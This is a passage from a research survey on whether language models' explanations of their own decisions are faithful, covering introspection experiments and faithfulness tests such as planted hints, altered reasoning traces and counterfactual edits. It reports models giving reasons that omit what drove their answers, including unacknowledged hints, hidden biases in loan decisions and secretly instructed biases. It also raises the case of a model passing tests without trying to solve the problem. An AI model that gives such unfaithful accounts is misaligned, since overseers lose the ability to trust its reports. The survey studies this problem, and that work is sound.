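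The gain from correct messages also came mainly from one kind of error. In 50 of the problems, the failed proof used the syntax of an obsolete version of Lean, and the error message revealed this. The model solved 25 of these with the correct message and 8 with only the failed proof. On the other 117, the message made no clear difference. A second, smaller model, DeepSeek-Prover, gained nothing from correct messages. For 37 of its 137 problems, the "wrong" message, which Li and Li had matched to the correct one by type and length, was identical to it, but excluding those problems didn't change the result.

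Small changes in wording had effects as large as changes in content. Adding the failure notice to the instruction cut the number of problems solved from 45 to 33, yet using the notice without the instruction resulted in 46. Researchers who test only one wording per condition could easily mistake such an effect for the value of a rationale.

İşcan's *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) found a similar pattern in code models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. It used 290 cases in which eight earlier programs had all failed. The models saw the failed program with either facts from the tests or the same number of generic bullet points. They solved a net 15 more cases with the facts, which is good evidence that the content of the facts helped. But they solved 26 cases when given the failed program and its facts, and also 26 when they retried with neither. İşcan's follow-up, *Form, Not Content?*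 (2026), turned error information into learned guidance for the model and could not distinguish its effect from that of placebos with the same form, including one with the errors shuffled.

Without a placebo, an experimenter may wrongly credit an effect to the content of the feedback. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) describes a loop in which models write software tests and see how well earlier ones worked. Feedback lowered the share of faults caught by about 6 points with one model and raised it by about 3 with another. A placebo, which gave coarse signs of progress without the details, had almost the same two effects, so the difference between the models is not good evidence that only the second could use feedback. The real feedback differed from the placebo by 0.13 and −0.50 points, and both intervals included zero.

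Most of these swaps involve error messages and test results, which software produces. Li and Li compared a model-written reflection with random words but not with a reflection on a different proof, so their results don't show whether a better reflection would have helped. Wang's picture swaps with REFLEX come closer to isolating the explanation's effect, but the critic in those tests had information that the model writing the code lacked.

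## Where a model's account of its own decision comes from

A model's explanation of its own candidate may make no use of the computation that produced the candidate. The model may still seem to have extra information, like Wang's critic, because it carried out that computation.

### Explaining by predicting text

A language model writes an explanation as it writes anything else, by predicting each word from the text so far. Suppose a model has just written the second packing rule, and the user asks why the rule avoids gaps between 5 and 20. The model predicts a reply from the problem, the rule and the question. In its training text, such questions are mostly followed by people's reasons for their own work, and a sentence about dead space fits that pattern.

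Ordinary training does not require the sentence to describe the computation behind the rule. Models first learn to predict human-written text, which does not describe the model's own computation. Later training rewards replies that people or other models rate highly, which makes explanations plausible but not necessarily faithful. Herrewijnen and colleagues go further and argue that models have no access to the process that generates their outputs.

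While a model reads and writes, it computes internal numbers called activations at every word, and it can use the earlier ones when producing later words. If it is asked to explain a decision in the same conversation, traces of the original computation are still available to it. Many search loops remove this possibility. ReEvo's reflection prompt, for example, contains two programs that the model wrote earlier in response to other prompts. The activations from writing them are gone, so the model reads its own programs as it would read anyone else's.

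### Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers

People also give mistaken reasons for their choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In one study, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and chose the rightmost pair about four times as often as the leftmost. They attributed their choices to qualities such as the fabric, and nobody mentioned position.

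*In Search of Introspection* (MacCoun, 1983) summarises Nisbett and Wilson as also proposing that people generate such answers from implicit causal theories. A shopper knows that people usually choose stockings for their quality, so she gives quality as her reason. An onlooker with the same theory would have guessed the same reason.

Like the shopper, a model can give the reason that usually goes with a choice, whether or not that reason played any part. But the two differ in at least two ways. First, the shopper's theory is about people, so it will often be right about her. A model's theory is also mostly about people, because it learned from their writing, but the model may solve a problem in a way that no person does. Second, researchers can record a model's activations, change a few of them and run it again, which they can't do with a shopper.

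The human evidence is disputed too. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study are wrong about what introspection is supposed to give people access to.

### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, adds 36 and 59 without writing out the steps. They built a more readable substitute for the model from 30 million "features", many of which respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. They mapped how the active features influenced one another and the answer.

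The map showed two parallel paths. One estimates the total by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives about 92. The other calculates only the exact last digit, by adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 to get a total ending in 5. Together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, and it correctly gives 95, but it is a mostly unfaithful account of what the model did. The traced computation does combine the 6 and the 9 to get the final 5. The account is wrong mainly about the tens, where the model estimated the total instead of carrying.

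Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while its method of adding developed as training adjusted its internal connections. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, adds that the model had to learn mental arithmetic without the help of such explanations.

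Because the map describes the substitute model, Lindsey and colleagues also tested parts of the map on the real one. One test had the model complete a journal citation whose year depended on a sum of this kind. Replacing the "6 plus 9" feature with a "9 plus 9" feature changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as the last-digit path implies. The method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The example shows that a model's account can differ from its computation, but not how often this happens.

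### Three sources of a correct explanation

If the model had happened to add by carrying, the same reply would have been faithful, and the model might have produced it in just the same way. An accurate self-explanation is therefore weak evidence that a model can observe itself. The accuracy can come from three sources:

| Source | Example from bin packing | Who else could write it |
|---|---|---|
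| Reading the output | "The rule avoids gaps between 5 and 20" | Anyone who can read the code |
| General knowledge of such tasks | "Small gaps are dead space" | Anyone who knows about packing |
| Access to internal states | "I worked out the 5 but guessed the 20" | Only the model that wrote the rule |

Researchers often call the kind of self-knowledge in the last row "privileged access". It can be hard to distinguish from the others. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) discuss a model that correctly inferred its own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks words. They consider this a minimal case of introspection, but they don't consider a model's description of how it wrote a creative piece to be introspection.

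*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) sets a higher standard, under which a model introspects only if its method is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. In the paper's experiments, models judged their own sampling temperature no better than that of other models. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that the clues are in the generated text, so a model that infers its temperature correctly does so by reading its output, which another model can read equally well.

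### Predicting one's own answers

To find evidence of privileged access, an experiment has to rule out the other two sources. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) did this by comparing a model with an outsider that had the same information. They asked, for example, what the second letter of the model's reply would be if it had to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model had to answer without writing any reasoning.

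They trained Llama 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama, then repeated the experiment with the models' roles swapped. The table gives accuracy on kinds of task that neither model had seen in this training.

| Model whose behaviour was predicted | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

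Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so the advantage can't be due to one being more capable. More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off after about 10,000 examples. In another test, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of another model's answers. Its self-predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%, although this training included no new examples of self-prediction.

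*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) offers a rival explanation, that differences in training data or built-in tendencies could alone make each of two models better at predicting itself. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites a test of judgements about language in which similarity between models largely explained the apparent self-knowledge. A later benchmark, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), is more favourable. It reports privileged access in leading models, though good performance didn't carry over easily between models or tasks.

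Even if models do have an advantage in predicting their own outputs, it may not help much in explaining a program. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model works out its likely answer internally and then reads off the requested property. This would explain why the method failed for long outputs, such as predicting the main character of a story the model would write. Most programs are long too. Self-prediction also covers only what a model would write, not why. When asked whether a hint or challenge would sway Llama's answer, Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o was right 76.5% of the time.

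### Reporting planted preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, came closer to testing whether models can report their reasons. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height. Each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing the models the weights.

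The models learned to choose accordingly. In separate conversations, Plunkett and colleagues asked them how heavily they weighed each attribute. The table gives the correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights estimated from their choices.

| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
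| After further training on accurate reports about other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

General knowledge can't explain the second row, because the weights were random and the original models couldn't guess them. The models weren't reading their own choices either, since they reported the weights in a separate conversation. But the reports were far from exact. A correlation of 0.54 means they accounted for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and 0.74 means about 55%. The best result Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is about 0.80.

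The researchers leave open whether the models introspected. Learning to choose by certain weights may also have taught the models to describe those weights, in which case their reports would be accurate without drawing on the decision process. The extra training also improved reports about preferences that the researchers hadn't planted, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. The models could have guessed some of these preferences using common sense, because a model's existing preferences probably resemble ordinary human ones.

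### Detecting an injected concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether a model has access to its own internal state by changing that state directly. Lindsey recorded the model's activations for a word such as "bread" and subtracted the average for other words, which left a pattern representing the concept. He then added this pattern to the model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

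A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent reply, reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. The model therefore couldn't succeed by inferring the injection from its own reply. At the best injection site and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Lindsey warns that other details in its replies, such as the thought feeling "overly intense", may be invented.

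Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to having a model explain an earlier output. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as the model's own reply and asked whether it had meant to write that. The model normally called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into its activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended. Its account of its own output evidently drew at least partly on those activations. The account was also wrong, because Lindsey had supplied both the word and the apparent intention.

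In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the first experiment with two large open models and 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B detected 53.9% of injections at the best injection site, but it correctly named the concept at most 13.9% of the time at any site. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". The wrong guesses showed no relation to the injected concept and tended to come earlier in the reply than the right ones.

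Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but cannot identify it, and then guess. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their own behavior. Even the detections need some caution, because in one setting where Qwen detected injections well, it also reported 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether models detect injections specifically or just anything unusual. In some trials, they left the activations unchanged and instead wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these trials as injections. The models couldn't reliably distinguish them from real injections even when the prompt offered both as options.

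Singh and colleagues also re-examined tests in which models predict labels computed from their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input words did about as well as the models or better, so the tests didn't require models to access their own internal states.

Even a very accurate report may draw on a shallow signal. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave an open model nine sentences, disturbed its activations during one of them, and asked which. The model was right 89.6% of the time in the best setting. But a simple classifier trained on the model's activations was right 99.1% of the time, and a similar classifier had reached 98.3% early in the model's training, when the model's own answers were no better than chance. The location was easy to recover, so the model could have reported it without any broader access to its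 own computation.

Models can also fail to report a state that affects them. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes an injected "pain" state that changed a model's behaviour and could still be detected in its activations as it answered. The model could be trained to name the state perfectly, but without that training, its rate of reporting the state was almost never higher than in matched control trials. Even accurate reports may depend on something that accompanies the state rather than on the state itself. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) calls this problem "causal bypass" and describes a training method that reduces it.

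*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks but neither universal nor reliable, which seems fair. Lindsey's two most capable models did best in his tests, so newer models may do better. But none of these experiments shows a model correctly explaining why it wrote a particular program.

### What a search loop can use

A search loop may not need a model that can report how it reached its own decisions. It needs an explanation of why a candidate works or fails, and a model can often infer this from the code, the test results and what it has learned about similar problems. The programmers in Olausson and colleagues' study used the same kind of evidence to explain GPT-4's programs better than GPT-4 did.

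In a search for a program that adds numbers, "carry the one" would be good advice even if the model giving it adds differently. A faithful account of the model's own method could be worse advice. For example, the model might estimate the total and then choose the nearest number with the right last digit, which works only if the estimate is off by less than 5. For 36 and 59, an estimate of 89 would give 85 instead of 95.

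Some facts about a candidate aren't available from any of the three sources. For example, Herrmann and Pallez found a hidden threshold of about 20 in a FunSearch rule. The model that wrote the rule may never have represented that number, so even perfect access to its own states might not have revealed it.

Privileged access could still save a search loop some evaluations. If a model could reliably report that it had worked out the threshold of 5 but guessed the 20, the loop could adjust the 20 first. Without such a report, the loop can vary both numbers and compare the scores.

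A model's access to its own decision process matters more when the question is about the model itself. Suppose a program passes every test, and its user wants to know whether the model was trying to solve the problem or only to pass the tests. The model can write a convincing answer from the code and general knowledge, but the program's score can't show whether that answer is true.

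## Testing whether the stated reason drove the decision

Researchers can rarely trace a decision through a model's computation, but they can change what the model reads and see whether the decision changes as the explanation implies. In the packing example, the model justified its second rule by writing that a gap smaller than the smallest item is dead space. An experimenter could raise the smallest item from 20 to 40 and ask for a rule again. If the model chose its upper threshold of 20 for the stated reason, the new threshold should be 40. If the model writes 20 again, the number probably came from somewhere else, such as a program in its training text.

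Experiments of this kind take five main forms.

| Test | What the experimenter does | What counts against the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Planted influence | Adds a hint or detail to the prompt | The decision changes, but the explanation omits the addition |
| Altered reasoning | Cuts, corrupts or rewords the reasoning trace | The answer stays the same |
| Self-written counterfactual | Has the model edit the input so that its own answer would change | The answer stays the same |
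| Supplied fact | Adds the fact that the model called missing | The choice stays the same |
| Prediction | Shows the explanation to an observer, who predicts the model's answers to similar questions | The predictions don't improve |

### Planted influences

Turpin and colleagues published the best-known early version of this test in 2023. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) recounts that they reordered the options in the prompt's multiple-choice examples so that the right answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern.

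Later experiments stated the hint in words. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added six kinds of hint to exam questions and counted how often a model that followed a hint acknowledged it in its reasoning trace. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives the rates as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

Young ran a similar experiment on 12 open models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that answer, which happened 10,276 times with the five text-based hints. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint as a reason. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that more explicit hints, changes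 to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement explain the difference.

The choice of judge alone can greatly change the results. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), compares Claude's verdicts on the same traces with those of a keyword search backed by a panel of three models.

| Planted hint | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 |
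|---|---|---|
| A professor favours this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Hidden data about the question lists this answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| All | 82.6% | 69.7% |

The ranking of the models also changed, with Qwen3.5-27B first by keywords and panel and seventh by Claude. Most of the disagreement concerned traces that mention a hint without presenting it as a reason. For example, a model might write that a professor favours B, then argue for B as though it had reached that answer independently. A keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement. But in these cases the model had switched to B only after reading the hint, so its argument probably doesn't fully explain its answer. Claude's stricter standard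 suits the question better, although Claude too can only judge from the text.

Using a rough keyword count, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but the prompt asked for a single answer, so the models may just have been brief. Either way, a search loop that stores the final reply and discards the trace would lose most of these acknowledgements.

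Models may be even less likely to report influences that help them, and in a search the influences that raise the score matter most. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

A planted hint is artificial, and it tests only whether the model reports that one influence. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for influences that nobody had planted. They tested seven models that decided whether to interview job candidates, approve loans or admit students. A language model read 30 applications for each task and proposed details that might matter, such as gender or the formality of the writing. For many applications, it then wrote one version with the detail and one without. The method flagged a detail if it shifted decisions significantly in one direction and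 the deciding model cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, it rejected one applicant, citing a high debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other with the explanation that good credit outweighed the same ratio. It cited religion in 12.4% of the decisions that flipped.

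The other unreported influences included gender, ethnicity, English proficiency and formal writing, and their effects were of similar size, between 1.5 and 6 points. But the models' explanations cited many other influential details, so the experiment doesn't show that explanations generally omit what influenced the decision.

To check their method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to follow certain biases, either secretly or openly. The method caught 85% of the secret biases and never wrongly reported an open one as hidden. It may still miss some biases that arise without instruction, because it counts a statement that religion was "not a factor" as citing religion, even if the statement is false. It also relies on a model to think of the right details and to edit them without changing anything else. Its results describe average behaviour, so a shift of 3.7 points doesn't show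 whether religion decided any particular application.

### Altered reasoning

If an answer depends on a reasoning trace, damaging the trace should often change the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20%, it continued from the error and got 6%, which wasn't among the options, then chose 4.67%. On this question, the model was clearly using its written steps.

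Lanham and colleagues also cut traces short and had the model answer from what remained. The full trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of easier science questions. The model could evidently answer most of the science questions without reasoning, so its trace was mainly a justification of an answer it would have given anyway. The researchers point out that such a justification can still be faithful, because a model may immediately settle on an answer for a particular reason and then state that reason.

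Two other tests checked whether something besides the trace's content was helping. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots was no better than answering directly, although newer models can benefit from filler, as described earlier. Rewording the reasoning barely changed accuracy, so the model didn't seem to rely on information hidden in the phrasing.

Current models often write much longer traces, much of which seems to come after the answer has settled. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stopped Qwen3 models after each sentence of reasoning and made them answer. Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of queries, and it wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. When it had to choose a software tool, its choice almost never changed.

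On other problems, the later steps matter more. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) reports that reasoning models lost just over half of their correct answers when they had only the first quarter of their traces. Even an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the remaining reasoning served no purpose, because the model may have been checking its work and would have changed its answer if it had found a mistake.

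Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, found another reason for caution when they altered the traces of nine reasoning models in seven ways and let each model continue. One problem asks for a two-digit number that, with a 5 written in front of it, is 12 less than nine times the original (64, since 564 = 9 × 64 − 12). The models still solved most problems of this kind after the researchers inserted false facts, wrong steps, random characters or the start of an unrelated argument.

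These models often responded to the damage with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" and then corrected it. Some kinds of damage made the traces more than three times as long. An answer can therefore survive because the model read the error and repaired it, although by the logic of the earlier test, its survival would suggest that the model ignored its reasoning. Rewording whole traces removed many of these expressions of doubt and, unlike in the 2023 experiment, lowered accuracy. The models had solved every test problem before, so recovery may be less common on harder ones.

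### Self-written counterfactuals

A model can also propose the change itself. Suppose it classifies a film review as positive and is then asked to edit the review as little as possible so that its answer would become negative. It might replace "gripping" with "tedious". The model then classifies the edited review in a separate query. If the answer is still "positive", the model was wrong about what would change its answer.

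Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues ran this test on ten models with 1 billion to just over 70 billion parameters (*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, 2026). The models classified film reviews and judged whether one sentence follows from another. The share of edits that changed the answer rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. This trend must soon level off, because the models already span about six doublings and the share can't exceed 100%.

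In one version, the model first identified the evidence behind its answer and then edited that evidence. The edits became smaller and overlapped more with the passages people had marked as important, but they changed the model's answer less often. Asking for a rationale first made the explanations look better to people but less accurate about the model. Keeping the original classification and the edit request in one conversation worked best in 12 of 20 settings.

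The effect of size is hard to attribute to self-knowledge. Replacing "gripping" with "tedious" requires predicting only that most readers, including the model itself, will consider the new review negative. Larger models write better edits and follow instructions more reliably, which could explain the trend. Kalyvas and colleagues didn't compare a model's own edits with edits by another model, so the experiment can't separate self-knowledge from general knowledge of language. They also tested only tasks with two possible answers, so each edit had only one possible target answer.

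### Supplying the missing fact

When a model says it rejected an option because information was missing, an experimenter can supply that information. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, gave open models a question and short profiles of several candidate answers. The models had to choose a candidate, name one they had ruled out, and say what its profile lacked. About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact.

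Rastogi tested whether a model's true complaints about the options it rejected drove its choices. Asked which of two films had the director who died later, Llama-3.1-8B chose *Nootrukku Nooru* and rejected *The Hole in the Wall*, saying that the latter's profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence to that profile giving the year of death as 2010 and asked again, without showing the model its earlier answer. The model switched to *The Hole in the Wall*. It kept its original choice when he instead added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length, or when he added either sentence to the profile of a film it hadn't mentioned. The death date was false, but this didn't affect the test because the model had complained only that the date was missing.

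The table compares these edits across all items. Each figure is an odds ratio, the number of items where only the first edit moved the choice to the edited candidate divided by the number where only the second did. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after correcting for all twelve tests.

| Comparison | Four candidates, three models | Four candidates, three other models | Six candidates, the first three models |
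|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact against irrelevant sentence, both added to the rejected candidate | 3.57* | 1.67 | 2.13 |
| The same two sentences, both added to an unmentioned candidate | 2.83 | 3.25 | 4.40* |
| Missing fact added to the rejected candidate, against an unmentioned one | 1.89 | 0.83 | 2.04* |
| Irrelevant sentence added to the rejected candidate, against an unmentioned one | 2.11 | 1.22 | 4.00* |

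The odds ratio of 3.57 comes from 25 items where only the missing fact changed the choice and 7 where only the irrelevant sentence did. That is a net difference of 18 in about 380 items, so even in this run the content of the added sentence rarely decided the outcome. The missing fact and the irrelevant sentence also differed in fluency. In the one-third of items where they were closest, the odds ratio fell to 2.00 and was no longer significant.

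The strongest result is the 4.00 in the last row (corrected p = 0.0008). It concerns where Rastogi added a sentence, not what the sentence said. The rejected candidate was often the model's second choice, so a small disturbance may have been enough to make it the first choice.

Rastogi's original software recorded a rejected candidate as the chosen one in 17.1% of the responses he could check. Uncorrected, these errors would have made six comparisons appear significant instead of four.

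Even if adding the missing fact to the prompt clearly changes the model's decision, its absence may have played no part in the original one. The model may also have complained about the missing fact only because it was asked for a reason. In a pilot, models gave this kind of rejection on 72.5% of items when asked for a reason and on 20.8% when not asked.

### Predicting what the model will do next

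A faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. If a model diagnoses heart disease and gives the patient's age as the reason, an observer can expect a different diagnosis for a much younger patient. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang et al., 2026) tested this on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets on subjects such as health, income and moral dilemmas, and the cases in each pair differed in at most two details.

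Five other models acted as observers. They saw a model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to the other, once with its explanation and once without. Explanations raised the observers' average accuracy for every model, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. Because accuracy can't exceed 100%, Mayne and colleagues also calculated how much of the possible improvement each explanation delivered:

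```
normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation - accuracy without)
                  / (1 - accuracy without)
```

For example, if an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, that is a third of the possible 30-point gain. The results ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. By dataset, the average was 42.8% for diabetes diagnoses but 6.0% for moral dilemmas.

Explanations misled all five observers in about 15% of cases for the worst model, Qwen3 0.6B, and in about 6% to 9% for the leading models. In one dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

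To test whether any sensible explanation of the answer would produce the improvement, regardless of which model wrote it, Mayne and colleagues replaced some explanations with ones from models in a different family that had given the same answer. The table gives the normalised gain for the three leading models in each family.

| Family | Own explanation | Another family's explanation | Difference in points |
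|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations were consistently better, but other models' explanations produced between 88% and 95% of the same gain. Most of the benefit therefore comes from information that another model can work out from the question and answer.

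Mayne and colleagues attribute the rest to privileged self-knowledge. Some models could reread their reasoning traces, but the Gemma models had none and still showed an advantage. But as with the planted preferences described earlier, the same beliefs could shape both a model's answers and its explanations, even if the model had no access to how it reached a particular answer.

### Why the tests disagree

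The effect of model size shows how differently the tests behave.

| Test | Result for larger models |
|---|---|
| Planted hints (Young) | No clear relationship with size |
| Altered reasoning (Lanham and colleagues) | Less faithful on most tasks |
| Self-written counterfactuals (Kalyvas and colleagues) | More faithful, by 12 points per doubling |
| Prediction (Mayne and colleagues) | More faithful in two open families, no clear trend among proprietary models |

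A larger model can answer more questions without writing out its reasoning, so altering the written reasoning has less effect on its answers. It is also better at editing a review. Neither result necessarily means that its explanations are more or less honest than a smaller model's. The experiments also used models from different years, which could account for some of the disagreement.

Tests can disagree about the same explanation. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, planted hints, collected the traces that didn't mention them, and replaced each trace with three dots. This changed the answer more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one. The model had therefore used some of these traces, even though they didn't mention the hint.

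Zaman and Srivastava argue that such an explanation may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no short text can include everything that influenced an answer. In support, they sampled many explanations for each question. When Gemma 3 4B was given the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it was close to 90%. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the result would be the same if each explanation independently had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint. A loop that stores one explanation would then usually store one that omits the hint. The smaller models rarely mentioned hints in hidden data or visual markers, however many explanations they wrote.

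Their most informative experiment separates two ways a hint can affect an answer. Suppose a model writes an old trace without the hint and a new trace with it, and the new trace doesn't mention the hint. P is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer.

```
direct effect   = P(question with hint, old trace)
                  - P(question alone, old trace)
indirect effect = P(question alone, new trace)
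                  - P(question alone, old trace)
```

If the hinted answer has a probability of 10% with the old trace and 35% with the new one, the indirect effect is 25 percentage points, even though the hint is no longer in the prompt. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero for all three small models on all three tasks, so the hint had changed the answer by changing the reasoning.

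Such a trace contains steps that affected the answer, but it hides why the model took them. It passes one test and fails the other because the tests check different claims. A reader can learn something from the trace about which argument led to the answer, but will be misled about why the model favoured that answer in the first place.

The model that judged whether traces mentioned a hint was inaccurate in this study. Only 36% of the traces it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it found 31% of the traces that mentioned it. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of the tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

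Some tests may not measure faithfulness well. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compared two models, one of which was known from an outside criterion to be more faithful. Removing the reasoning changed the more faithful model's answers less, so a test based on removal ranked the two models in the wrong order.

### Do these tests suit self-explanations?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that tests based on altered inputs are poorly suited to language models. Models can answer the same prompt differently across runs, and small changes such as a missing comma can affect the answer. A model may also ignore the altered passage and answer from its own knowledge, or respond to something artificial about the edit. In any of these cases, a change in the answer, or the lack of one, is weak evidence for or against the explanation.

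Good experiments can measure most of these problems. Rastogi asked every question again without an edit, and the choice stayed the same all 1,264 times. He then used irrelevant sentences to measure how much editing alone affected the models' choices. The large effect of location supports Herrewijnen and colleagues' warning about sensitivity to the prompt, but it was found only because the experiment had a control for it. Mayne and colleagues avoided artificial edits by using pairs of real cases.

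They also estimated that an observer who always predicted a model's most likely answer would have reached a normalised gain of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were 35.6% and 34.9%, so randomness in the models' answers explains only part of the shortfall.

Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that when a model answers from its own knowledge, this can count as evidence against its explanation. If a model attributes its answer to certain words but gives the same answer without them, the explanation is probably wrong.

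Their objection is stronger when someone wants to check a single explanation. Averages over thousands of cases can show that a model's explanations are somewhat informative, or that they regularly omit an influence, but they can't show whether a particular explanation is faithful. Repeating one query many times, with and without a change to it, can show how the model tends to respond, but each repetition is a new decision rather than the one the model explained.

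These tests are harder to apply to programs. Most of the experiments used a choice among a few fixed answers, where it is obvious whether the decision has changed. A model asked twice for a packing rule may write two different programs based on the same idea, and Mayne and colleagues describe extending their measure to free text as an open problem. An experimenter could avoid part of this difficulty by tracking one feature of the program, such as the upper threshold. If the threshold follows the smallest item over many repeated runs, the sentence about dead space is probably a fair account of how the model usually sets it, though the rest of the program would need separate tests.

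## Training models on rationales: rewarding usefulness and rewarding faithfulness

Most of the loops described so far changed only the prompt, not the model's weights. Researchers can also train a model on rationales that have passed some test, so that it writes more rationales like them. The choice of test matters more when training changes the weights, because whatever the test rewarded then affects the model's output on every later task.

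### STaR

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, built a generate-and-test loop in which the candidates are rationales and the evaluator is an answer key. A round goes like this:

1. The model reads a question and a few worked examples, then writes a rationale followed by an answer.
2. If the answer is right, the loop keeps the rationale.
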